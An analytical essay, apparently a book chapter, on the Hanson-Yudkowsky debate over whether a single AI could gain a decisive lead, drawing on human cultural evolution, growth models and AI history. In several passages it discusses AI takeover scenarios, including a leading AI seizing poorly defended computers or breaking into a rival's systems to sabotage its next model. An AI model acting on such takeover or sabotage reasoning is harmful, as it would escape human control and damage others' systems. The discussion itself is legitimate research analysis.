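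Knowledge from distant fields could help too. Suppose Cyc contains an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within. It could then suggest a matching rule for medicine and fill in most of the details itself.

Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, but he admitted in 2011 that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He suggested that Cyc might need more content, or that Lenat had collected the wrong kind. Such explanations make the theory hard to test, since its supporters can always say that a failed machine didn't know enough. Yudkowsky's view has a similar weakness, because he can say that any failed design lacked the right insight.

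Under Lenat's principle, knowing more makes an agent learn faster, so the agent that knows most should pull ahead. To show that agents would instead stay at similar levels, Hanson also needed to argue that they would get much of their content from each other.

### Many small improvements

One of Hanson's examples was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one seemed to have a good chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a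 few big ideas.

Yudkowsky thought the computer mouse was the wrong comparison for AI, because a mouse helps its user without changing the user's brain, while an AI could improve the part of itself that makes the improvements.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. A chunky insight arrives as one big discovery instead of many small ones. He reasoned that for an AI to go from obscurity to world domination in a few weeks, a team would have to find an insight so powerful that its AI could then look for more of them faster than all other teams combined. After a few rounds, the AI would also have to learn well enough to overtake the rest of the world's specific knowledge. Hanson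 didn't count software's general advantages over brains, such as speed, because every competing team would have them.

He gave several reasons to think such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people use old methods more vigorously. Recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, had combined many small contributions.

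The evidence from AI could only cover the years up to 2011. The research on innovation is broader, but it describes what usually happens, and Yudkowsky needs only one exception. Hanson himself counts three times when a set of innovations greatly changed the world economy's growth rate. He answers that farming and industry spread, so people who adopted them late still gained a lot.

A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a leader might not need large insights if it could find small ones quickly enough. The first AI that is better at research than any human might produce 10 or 100 times as many insights a week. If each of 100 small insights makes a system 1 percent better, together they make it 2.7 times as good. This is a good objection, but faster research helps a single leader only if its rivals don't soon have equally good AIs.

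Hanson didn't change his mind. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought new attention to the idea in 2014, he responded with a post titled *I Still Don't Get Foom* (LessWrong Wiki, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

### Chimpanzees and calculators

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines two observers arguing about early humans before civilisation exists. The sceptic notes that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome with these humans, and predicts that chimpanzees will be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. Yudkowsky admitted that the story was only an analogy and proved nothing, but it does show how wrong it can be to assume that a small change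 in a brain must have a small effect.

Hanson thought that humans outcompeted other species because they could accumulate insights through culture. Culture is of little use until a species has enough of it, so a slight improvement in language or memory could have had an enormous effect without any great advance in the brain's architecture. He also argued that a fourfold increase in brain size didn't rule out that evolution had run into diminishing returns.

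Both explanations fit the outcome, but they imply different things about AI. If humans won through better brain design, an AI with a better design might beat rivals that could read everything it had read. If humans won through culture, chimpanzees lost because they couldn't copy what humans knew, whereas rival AI companies could probably copy each other much more easily.

Yudkowsky also argued that knowing how to generate knowledge is better than being given it, and illustrated this with arithmetic. A machine that stores every sum of two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 needs a million entries and still can't add 1 and 1,001. A short program that adds can do this without storing any sums.

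Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree with this. It is harder to say how much of the world resembles arithmetic. A doctor can't use a short rule to work out which drugs cause a rash, and a lawyer can't use one to work out what a particular judge thinks of late filings. An AI would have to collect such facts or get them from someone who had already collected them.

### Would AIs trade what they know?

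Hanson expected AIs to do a lot of this trading. As Yudkowsky understood him, many AIs, each with its own specialities, would buy and sell knowledge and skills so widely that the whole economy would take off together. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely for two reasons.

One of his arguments was that a specialist AI able to match humans in a field like biology research would need nearly everything that makes a mind general. He compared an AI that could do only biology research to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

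Yudkowsky also thought that knowledge would be hard to trade. If two AIs see an apple and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same code. The problem is worse if their architectures differ. In 2008, a programmer building a chess program could get records of old games but not what another program had learned from them, and it was easier to do the learning again. An AI would find it even harder to sell improvements it had made to its own code. He concluded that each AI's improvements would mostly stay inside it and compound there.

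Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on a few standards. He argued that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to publish papers, but companies selling software had good reasons to share standards. He wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch" rarely beat established groups that pool their improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

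Hanson's point about standards seems right, because Yudkowsky's evidence came from research programs that nobody had seriously tried to make compatible. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that the cheaper computing becomes, the less an AI saves by buying knowledge it could work out from the same data.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer than their slogans suggest, as a short exchange about babies showed. Yudkowsky asked whether a baby learns from raw data. Hanson said that it does, but that its genes also predispose it to expect certain kinds of patterns, and its parents direct its attention to useful ones. Yudkowsky answered that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that the AI would start with less built in. Hanson then explained that "info" included not only facts such as the capital of France but also anything in the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well.

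By that definition, some of what Yudkowsky called architecture is content. He and Hanson still disagreed about how much content an AI would have to inherit. Hanson thought it would need "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", while Yudkowsky thought it could learn most of what it needed while running.

### Is intelligence in the brain or in civilisation?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, went further than Hanson in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his summary of the essay, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he writes that human intelligence is "largely externalized", contained more in our civilisation than in our brains. People with very high IQs today don't take over the world, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, who would never have learned to read, would have had little chance to use that gift.

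Chollet concludes from this that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than humans, though civilisation as a whole may do so over a long time. He expects that AIs will likewise contribute to civilisation, which will use them to build better AIs, but that no AI will do this alone.

Yudkowsky, who works at MIRI, answered him in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a mind with 100 times as much brain or a million times the speed. It would have been a mistake, for example, to conclude that no human could build a rocket because the smartest chimpanzee never did.

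Chollet had also denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no method beats chance when we average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. It has patterns, and some methods can find a wider range of patterns than others. His example is Laplace's rule for guessing how a possibly unfair coin will land. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives

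$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

A specialist, by contrast, always puts the chance of heads at 73 percent. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the specialist is right from the start, while Laplace's rule starts at 50 percent and reaches about 72.5 percent after 73 heads and 27 tails. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the specialist stays at 73 percent no matter how many flips there are, while Laplace's rule gives about 8 percent after 7 heads and 93 tails.

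The specialist's number is a piece of content, and Laplace's rule is a general method. In this example the content saves about 100 flips, which is almost nothing if a flip takes a second. But if each flip is a two-year drug trial, and the trials have to run one after another, an agent using the general method would need about two centuries to catch up. An agent that could buy the trial results would be far ahead of a smarter one that had to start from scratch.

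Yudkowsky rightly says that Chollet can't conclude that an AI needs so much experience that progress will be slow just because it needs some. It would be just as wrong to assume that it needs only a little. The amount probably varies a great deal between fields and is smallest where an AI can practise inside a computer, as AlphaGo Zero did when it taught itself the board game Go.

Yudkowsky argues that a crowd doesn't always beat an individual, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of people who planned their moves together online with help from four strong players. The game suggests that human brains combine badly when they can communicate only by talking. But Kasparov had also learned from generations of other people's games. His win shows that one mind can beat many others with access to the same accumulated knowledge, but it doesn't show that he could have won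 without that knowledge.

Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems usually progress linearly or level off, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, as people keep finding ways around the bottlenecks. This is a good answer to Chollet, but it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own view. The world economy improves itself through billions of people who trade with and copy each other, which looks more like Hanson's future than like one AI outgrowing everyone else.

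### Many services instead of one mind

K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* offers a related picture, in which AI services each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Developers use existing services to build better ones, so AI research could speed up greatly without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services might do anything that a superintelligent agent could.

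Yudkowsky's toaster argument applies here too, since some jobs seem to require a very general mind. But a service could have broad knowledge and still have no aims beyond its current task. A more serious difficulty is that customers may not want to manage hundreds of separate services. They may prefer an agent that runs a whole project for them, and competition would reward companies for selling one.

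Drexler's picture also leaves open how many independent powers there would be, since one company could own most of the services.

### When does a lead become decisive?

How far ahead a leader gets depends on how fast AI improves and how long its rivals take to catch up. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every $T$ months and a rival follows the same path $L$ months later. At any time $t$, the leader is ahead by a factor of

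$$\frac{2^{t/T}}{2^{(t-L)/T}}=2^{L/T}.$$

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | Leader's advantage with a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | about 4,100 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | about 4.5 million billion times |

A three-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if capability doubles every year, but it could be enough to take over the world if capability doubles every week.

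The leader may also have to beat several rivals at once. Suppose ten rivals, each three months behind, join forces and their capabilities simply add up. To outweigh them, the leader must be more than ten times as capable as each one. This takes about 3.3 doublings in three months, or one every 27 days. Millidge (2026) thinks such coalitions are likely because weaker AIs would see the threat coming and unite against the strongest.

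How quickly rivals copy improvements can matter as much as how quickly the leader makes them. If rivals can copy every improvement within two days, the leader is never more than two days ahead. Even if capability doubled every week, that lead would amount to only 22 percent. A runaway leader therefore needs both fast growth and a way to stop rivals from copying its improvements.

So far the doubling time has been constant, which keeps the leader's advantage constant too. Yudkowsky expected it to shrink. If human researchers take 18 months to double the speed of computers, he asked, what happens once the researchers run on those computers? In the simplest version, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the whole infinite series is over in three years. We can describe this and slower cases with one equation for capability $C$:

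$$\frac{dC}{dt}=kC^{p}.$$

If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays the same. If $p$ is less than 1, the ratio shrinks. For example, if $p$ is one half and both start from nearly nothing, a leader with a three-month head start is 1.8 times as capable as its rival after a year but only 1.05 times after ten years. If $p$ is more than 1, the ratio grows. Yudkowsky's simple series corresponds to $p=2$, where capability would become infinite on a certain date. No real system could do that, but small leads become very large as that date approaches. A leader 90 days ahead is 4 times as capable as its rival when it is 30 days from that date, and 91 times as capable when it is one day away.

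Hanson objected to high values of $p$, arguing that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Yudkowsky allowed for some bottlenecks. In the MIRI reply, he guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, because they would still have to wait for experiments to run. But even that would make growth faster than exponential, unless improvements also became much harder to find.

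### Reasons to expect slow doubling

Millidge leans towards slow doubling, though without much confidence. Yudkowsky's early scenarios assumed that an AI could think about as fast as a processor performs single operations, billions of times a second, but Millidge says today's AIs produce at most a few thousand tokens a second. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a company with a three-month lead may not finish even one cycle before its rival begins the same one. Returns also diminish, since developers must multiply their training resources for each equal improvement in how well a model predicts text. Even with a very capable AI, nobody can build power stations and chip factories in a week.

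Millidge gives Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing power, as a possible example of improvement continuing without diminishing returns. But Yudkowsky had noted in 2008 that the same rise could result from diminishing returns combined with investment that grows even faster.

Slow training cycles don't rule out a large lead, because each cycle might bring a large improvement. If a cycle takes three months, a three-month lead is a lead of one cycle. That cycle might double capability, or multiply it by 100 if it includes one of Hanson's chunky insights.

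Millidge also describes how the cycles could become shorter. Developers can change the software around a model, such as its tools, without retraining it, and future AIs might keep learning as they work. The leader could also extend its lead by breaking into a rival's computers and quietly damaging the rival's next model. Millidge's reasons therefore seem fairly strong for AI as companies build it now, and weaker for systems that learn differently.

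### Ability, sharing and gain

The debate often mixes three questions: what makes a system capable, whether others can share it, and who captures the gain. Hanson tends to link content with sharing, and Yudkowsky tends to link architecture with a single winner, but neither link is necessary.

Content can be very hard to share. A drug company may have secret records of 50,000 failed experiments, and if Lenat was right, an AI trained on them would also learn faster from the next experiment. The company could get far ahead this way without any new insight into how thinking works. But a great insight about architecture might fit on one page, so an employee who changes jobs could take it to a rival. Yudkowsky himself expected general algorithms to be among the easier things for AIs to trade, if the AIs were sophisticated enough to understand them.

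Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about sharing than about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson listed conditions that tend to widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and early wins that make later ones easier. Leaks, shared standards and a need for each other's products tend to narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added conditions of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. Companies and governments can influence many of these conditions. For example, a law that made it easier for staff to move between AI companies would probably narrow the gap even if architecture were all that mattered.

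AIs that share knowledge don't necessarily share the gains from it. Two AIs can use the same design, but if one takes over poorly defended computers, it can keep the other out. Humans might also gain little even if AIs trade a lot with each other. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, and compared humanity to "a country that no one can invest in". He thought AIs could all outpace humans even if they remained evenly matched with each other.

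One partial remedy on Hanson's list is for competitors to own large shares in each other, so that they mind less who wins. People could similarly own shares in every AI company, and would then profit whichever one pulled ahead, as long as the winner still had to honour the shares.

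## What does human cultural evolution show about content and ability?

Both sides of the debate cited humans as evidence because humans pulled far ahead of their nearest relatives. Hanson attributed this mostly to culture, while Yudkowsky gave more credit to brains. Anthropologists and psychologists have argued over much the same question with more evidence. Much of that evidence concerns *cumulative culture*, know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could reinvent it.

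### Starving where others lived well

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there sewed clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is just thick enough. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there are no trees. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow and wait beside it in the dark, sometimes for hours. Most people could learn these skills from someone who had them, but hardly anyone could work them all out in time to survive.

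Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped it at King William Island. When food ran short, the crew set off on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their food tins. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the island and asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds. He and his crew survived two winters there.

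The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men. They numbered more than a hundred, and many were ill, while Amundsen had only six companions to feed.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, and their numbers fell. They were healthy, knew the place and remembered all three tools, but couldn't reinvent them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they took up all three immediately.

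### Why copying isn't enough

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying does not make a population better adapted if its only benefit is to save individuals the effort of learning for themselves. Imitators spread at first because they avoid this effort. As they become common, more of them copy other imitators, whose information may be out of date. They stop spreading when they do no better than people who learn for themselves, and by then the population's average success is the same as it was before imitators appeared.

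Culture therefore has to improve what people know as well as spread it. People can do this by starting from the previous generation's best design, or by copying whoever is most successful, even if they don't know why that person succeeds.

In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down his paddle to aim. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European ship's rudder, but the plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and were so embarrassed by their work that they hid the plates under the waterline. The hidden plates kept the kayaks steady, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel. Reimer's reasoning started the process, but the crucial improvement came about because his imitators were embarrassed.

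### Toddlers and apes

If humans are simply cleverer than apes, young children should do better at every kind of mental task. If humans succeed mainly by learning from each other, children should at first stand out only in social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using simple tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

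Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59 percent. In the social trials, children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent. Chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward.

This is good evidence that children are ready to learn from others before they are much better than chimpanzees at handling objects. But the experimenter was always human, which may have made the social tasks harder for the apes, even though they had grown up around people. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. Children's reasoning about objects keeps improving long after the age of two, and the experiment can't show how much of that improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain growth.

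### How a population could lose its skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Bone tools appear at older Tasmanian sites but disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) suggested that Tasmania lost its more difficult skills because too few people were left to learn from.

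In his model, everyone in a group of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$, but results vary, and $\beta$ measures how much. By luck or experiment, a few learners may do better than their teacher, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more learners there are, the better the best is likely to be. Average skill $\bar z$ changes in each generation by

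$$\Delta\bar z=-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N).$$

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many possible teachers. (The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve that Henrich used for learners' results.) Skill holds steady when the two cancel, which gives a critical population of

$$N^*=e^{\,\alpha/\beta-0.577}.$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, the critical population is about 616. Henrich estimated that Tasmania, with about 4,000 inhabitants, had 800 to 1,000 effective learners. The table compares pools of 800 and 4,000 learners and gives the change in skill as a multiple of $\beta$.

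| Difficulty of copying ($\alpha/\beta$) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

When the pool shrinks, a skill with a ratio of 8 begins to decay, while easier skills keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich thought this fitted Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. To rule out the climate as the cause, he pointed to the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who had bows, nets and barbed spears. They lived in a similar or colder place but kept in touch with larger groups to the north. But he had no measurements of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for any real skill, so we can't use the model to predict which skills 800 people would lose.

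### Did Tasmania really lose its hardest skills?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the Tasmanian record doesn't fit the model, in which the hardest skills are lost first. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and making bark canoes, all of which are harder. Henrich calls the canoes crude, though Vaesen's group calls them seaworthy.

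Vaesen's group also doubts that people copy the best person available, because children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen had already criticised the model's assumptions about copying in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. In his simulations, population size made no difference if everyone copied the most common behaviour. Later simulations gave the same result when everyone copied a parent.

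Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best person only occasionally, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. The dispute is therefore about whether people ever look beyond their families for the best teacher, which seems to vary by society and by skill.

Comparisons across societies give mixed results too. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two, both of food-producing societies, supported population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Surveys reviewed in *Expanding the causal menu* found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of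 food running out predicts complex tools better than population density does. Larger farming societies also have more specialists, who could improve a craft simply by practising it more.

The critics seem right that population size alone doesn't explain how complex a society's tools are, but this doesn't show that lone inventors can account for that complexity. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks because the people who could build them died, and that explanation doesn't depend on Henrich's formula.

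### Is learning from others a general ability?

Franklin's men could have learned from the Netsilik, whereas chimpanzees living next to the same camp would never have learned to sew. The capacity to learn from others and improve on what one learns might therefore be a general ability that evolved once, in our lineage, with culture as its main product.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* that humans get past the defences of plants and animals by reasoning about cause and effect. Defences such as poison, armour and speed take many generations to evolve, but humans can work out how to overcome them within a lifetime. Language lets people share what they work out, and cooperation gives them a reason to. Pinker thinks reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful.

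One of his examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked the burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it, so that the others could hear where the knot was and dig there. They found the armadillo on the next attempt. They had inherited some of this method and made up the rest on the spot.

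Yudkowsky's comparison with apes can accommodate culture in the same way, if a small change in the brain made culture possible. Boyd and colleagues also accept that humans have an unusual evolved talent for learning from each other. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, go further, arguing that accurate copying and teaching evolved as adaptations to hunter-gatherer life, in which people moved between camps and worked with non-relatives. If so, sharing knowledge and the ability to do it each helped produce the other.

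Pinker still disagrees with Boyd's group about how well people understand what they pass on. People often can't explain why the good practices they follow work, though they usually should be able to if those practices came mainly from reasoning. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the taboo. Children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the plainly unnecessary steps, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them.

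Skipping steps that seem to make no difference can be a mistake. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. Cyanide in amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a clever cook who dropped such steps might slowly poison her family.

These cases favour Boyd's group, although they all involve causes that are hard to see. The armadillo hunters, by contrast, could hear at once whether their idea had worked. Reasoning probably contributes more where feedback is quick, and inherited practice where feedback is slow or misleading.

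A cleaner test would vary content and ability separately. If ability matters more, a better learner that starts with very little content should soon overtake a worse one that has inherited a lot. If content matters more, giving the worse learner more of it should close most of the gap. Nobody can run this test on people, because every human brain grows up in some culture, but developers can run it on AI.

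### Populations of machines

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define the term as culture that machines produce or pass on. They expect machines to reduce the information loss that occurs whenever people learn from each other. When an agent copies a skill as a file, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Henrich's formula are both zero. One surviving copy then preserves the skill as well as a million would, so AI agents are unlikely to lose it, but exact copying doesn't improve it either.

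To improve, agents have to try different things and keep what works. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) tested this with groups of different language models. A model's proposed solution entered the group's shared memory only if all the other models verified it. The models then trained on the solutions in memory. The groups kept improving from round to round on four sets of reasoning problems.

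Henrich's formula suggests why using different models helps. Suppose agents teach each other in words, which brings back some copying loss, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 7. If the agents are all copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, their results vary less, which lowers $\beta$. If this halves $\beta$, the ratio rises to 14 and the critical population rises from 616 to about 675,000. Real agents won't follow the formula exactly, but it implies that a varied group can accumulate know-how with far fewer members than a uniform one.

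But one company could own such a group. OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents were already a larger pool of learners than Tasmania had, and a company can vary its agents' instructions and training on purpose. In human history, knowledge has built up best among many minds, but we can't infer that the minds must have many owners, because until recently nobody could own 10,000 minds that shared everything they learned.

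Separate owners may still have an advantage if their agents know different things. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that invent things separately, then mix through migration and combine their inventions into new ones. Rival companies could gain in the same way if they were willing to trade.

### Can people learn what machines discover?

Weaker competitors don't need to match a machine's ability if they can learn what it finds. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Players earned points by choosing ten moves through a network, and the best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, so they rarely try this. A simple learning program found the strategy in under five minutes by practising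 on 1,000 networks.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves, without knowing whether it was human or machine.

In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. All 15 populations with machines learned the strategy, and nine kept it in every later generation, even after the machines were gone. By the last generation, every player in those 15 populations had a chain of teachers that led back to a machine.

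The machines' advantage came from ability, since they could search far more widely than people. The strategy they found was content, which people could use without being able to search like a machine. This suggests that competitors might stay roughly level, but the experiment made learning easy. Unlike a company's rivals, who may be kept from seeing its methods and results, players could watch every move and see who scored best. Even so, six populations lost the strategy. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, later learners didn't adopt the AI's better solutions at all.

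Some discoveries may be impossible for people to learn. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not given biologists intuitions that would let them predict those shapes without it. People can benefit from such a system only while its owner lets them use it.

### Would human values come with human knowledge?

Today's language models learn from so much human writing that they start with more of our culture than any person has. In *Two Visions of Heritage*, a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that accumulated content implicitly contains values as well as beliefs. He expected people eventually to build AIs by moving the content of human minds into new architectures. The AIs would inherit some of our values, though those values would keep changing as they always have. Yudkowsky thought an AI could know all about human values without sharing any of them.

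Amundsen's story supports Yudkowsky here. Amundsen learned the Netsilik's skills and adopted their sleds and clothing without taking on their goals. He later used what he had learned to pursue his own ambition, racing Robert Falcon Scott to the South Pole.

Values sometimes spread with practices. Chili peppers burn, and infants dislike them, but in many places children learn to enjoy them because the people around them do. Boyd and colleagues suggest that cooking meat with chilies protected people from disease, so a useful practice and a taste for it spread together. This works because humans tend to want what the people they admire want. Researchers tried to give rats a taste for chilies using rewards, but failed. Whether an AI picks up our values along with our practices also depends on how it learns.

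A language model learns to predict both kind and fraudulent letters, so it has to model both kindness and fraud. Later training makes some of this behaviour much more likely than the rest. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) warns against treating the resulting patterns as internalised values, and describes them as culturally recognisable but "internally unstable". Reliable fair dealing may be enough for a customer, whatever produces it. But if an agent stops being fair when someone rewords a request, competition could easily remove its fairness.

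Exact copying may protect values better than imitation does. A boy who admires his uncle's bow may copy its thickness, taper and lashing, even if only the lashing makes it shoot further. In the same way, a company that copies a successful model copies its honesty and sense of humour along with its skill. Traits that do little to reduce a model's success could survive this way for a long time. They are more likely to be lost if the company trains a new model only on the old one's finished work, because work such as a tax return shows little of a trait like humour.

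Some values are also part of the knowledge. Scientists can't build on each other's results unless most of them report honestly, so AIs that took over science would have a practical reason to keep that norm, but no such reason to keep a love of music.

The inheritance may also shrink. In three days, AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without using anything people had learned about the game. The more agents learn this way, the less of their knowledge will come from us. Human writing is also changing, so models that learn from it in the future will partly be learning from earlier models. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that the AI systems researchers use to measure culture now also help to create it.

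Developers could test whether models pick up human values along with technical knowledge by giving two models the same technical training but letting only one read novels, letters and arguments about right and wrong. Both would then learn a trade by trial and error in a competitive market. If technical knowledge is enough to pass on our values, both models should treat their customers well. If only the well-read one does, developers will have to pass on values deliberately. If neither does, the market has probably taught them different values.

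## What does the record of AI since 2008 show about content and ability?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson had to argue mostly from evidence about brains, economies and a few old programs. They had better evidence by 2017, when the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. It was close to the kind of machine Yudkowsky had in mind, but he and Hanson disagreed about how much it proved.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky interpreted AlphaGo Zero's success in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from expert games and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games, and it was stronger than every earlier version. It did better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky thought this supported his earlier claim that "human intelligence is crap and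 our accumulated skills are crap". He added that one laboratory had done this with a simple design, whereas Hanson's theory implied that it would need parts from many specialised suppliers. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program rewriting its own code.

Hanson answered that computer science has always had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that most real jobs need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the main difficulty. He thought the most broadly capable systems would provide better evidence, because people could see how complex those turned out to be.

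Go is unusually easy to learn by self-play because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a war game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing, began by imitating humans. So Hanson had good reason to call the evidence weak, though his answer would apply to almost any single program. One reader who leaned towards his view said it would count against the view if AI systems kept becoming more capable over the years without becoming more complex.

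### Simple designs and enormous inputs

Language models have come close to meeting that condition. Nearly all of them use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, and the same model can draft a contract and write a program without a separate part for each job. Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in the debate, because general systems needed so little architectural complexity.

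But these simple designs need enormous inputs, especially of human writing. When Google described its PaLM 2 model in 2023, it credited 18 people with work on the data, more than it credited with work on the architecture. Even more people had worked on the computing infrastructure.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had eventually beaten methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This history is evidence against the approach of Cyc, the project in which people entered facts by hand, but not against human knowledge as such, because a machine can also learn from what people have written.

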